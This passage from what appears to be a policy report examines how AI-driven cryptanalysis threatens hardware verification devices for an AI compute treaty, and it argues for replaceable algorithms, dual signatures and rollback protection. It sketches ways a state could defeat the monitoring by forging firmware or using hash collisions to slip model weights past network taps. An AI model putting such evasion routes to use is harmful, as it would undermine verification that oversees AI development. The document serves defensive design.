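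AI agents could also act as thousands of additional red teamers. But copies of one model may try similar attacks and overlook the same flaw, so their tests are not independent. A mix of different models and human specialists would give better evidence. Testers would still need real hardware for attacks that involve drilling, probing or heating a device.

### AI as an attacker

The attacker has the same tools. The low-trust monitoring design already assumes that the states trying to defeat it have AI to help them.

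Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an August letter whose AI industry signatories predicted that AI-assisted attacks would become more numerous and complex in the following months. They also thought defenders had a temporary opportunity to fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years.

Whether verification engineers could benefit from this opportunity depends on when someone finds the flaw. If AI finds it before installation, engineers can repair the design, and the programme may finish sooner than it would have with human testing. If a rival's AI finds it after installation, the repair could take a few weeks if the flaw is in software, or years if it is in the chip. Stronger AI therefore speeds up the early stages but makes it less certain that the finished system will last.

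Cryptography provides the clearest evidence so far. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared secret key. Neither result affected systems in use. The HAWK result was easy to confirm because anyone could run the attack against a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours and check whether it recovered the secret key.

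On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They told the government promptly and are withholding their methods.

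### Why verification devices need replaceable algorithms

Almost every device covered by the table's estimates depends on signatures, hashes or both. Even if the enclosure around the real key were perfect, a state that could forge signatures could load false firmware, answer location checks from the wrong chip or produce certificates for training runs that broke the rules.

Hashes are vulnerable in a different way. If the prover could create two different records with the same hash, it could send part of a secret model past a network tap and later show the inspectors an innocuous answer to a customer instead.

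For a sound 256-bit hash, finding any two records that match takes about 2^128 attempts, or around ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. If a mathematical discovery reduced the work to 2^70 attempts, the same machine would need about 20 minutes. Faster computers alone are very unlikely to produce a change on that scale, but a discovery like this can make a device unsafe within a week, even if it has looked safe for decades.

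Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms they had weakened, but signatures are more likely to be affected than hashes, because the recommended remedy is a switch to post-quantum cryptography. The National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December, which the companies say referred to their discoveries, also focuses on public-key algorithms, which include ordinary digital signatures. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency tells organisations to inventory these algorithms and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. The advisory treats the ability to replace an algorithm as no less important than the algorithm's strength.

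According to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency behind the advisory thinks some equipment that organisations buy today may be impossible to secure later. This warning applies to a compute treaty because a guarantee processor with one permanent signature algorithm would be such equipment. If the algorithm failed, the parties would have to replace the processor, which would take at least two more years if it were built into the chip.

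Choosing a post-quantum algorithm does not remove the problem. HAWK was one, and Otto reports that separate research has left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" over the long run in the mathematics behind two of the government's standards, although the research does not break them in practice. A safer device would accept a firmware update only if it carried two signatures based on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker would have to defeat both at once. If one failed, the parties could use the other to authorise its replacement.

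The replacement process needs protection too, because a state could try to reinstall old firmware that still uses the broken algorithm. Petrie and Aarne describe an existing defence called rollback protection, in which the device stores a version number in secure memory and refuses any earlier version of the firmware.

Engineers would also have to rehash the old records. Before attacks on the old hash became practical, the audit facility could load the stored traffic, confirm that it matched the old hashes and calculate new ones with a stronger algorithm. If the parties waited too long, the prover might already have prepared false records that matched the old hashes. Rehashing requires the original traffic, which is a reason to keep it for as long as the treaty might need it, even though storing it is expensive.

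Making algorithms replaceable conflicts with keeping devices simple. Ideally, nobody could reprogram the taps in the low-trust design, because an update channel gives an attacker another way in. To change the algorithm, technicians would therefore have to replace the tap or its hashing component while both sides watch. That is reasonable for a box on a cable, but replacing every tap in a large data centre would take time and create opportunities for sabotage.

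Another advantage of the low-trust system is that it never sends the prover's confidential data out of the building, even in encrypted form. DiMolfetta reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they may be able to read once the encryption fails. A flexHEG that encrypts data as it leaves the enclosure would give an eavesdropper encrypted data to store.

Planning for replacement from the start should add little to the schedule. New US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027, so suppliers will have reason to make suitable parts. Changing an existing system is slower. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems, and are now hurrying to do it by the first half of 2027. The US federal government's deadline is 2030.

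A treaty would require two rival governments to make the same change together, which could be awkward because the December discoveries told American officials about weaknesses that their Chinese counterparts may not know about. If the United States proposed an algorithm for the treaty's devices, China could reasonably wonder what else American laboratories had found. Requiring two signatures would also help with this, because each government could choose one of the algorithms and would not have to trust the other's choice.
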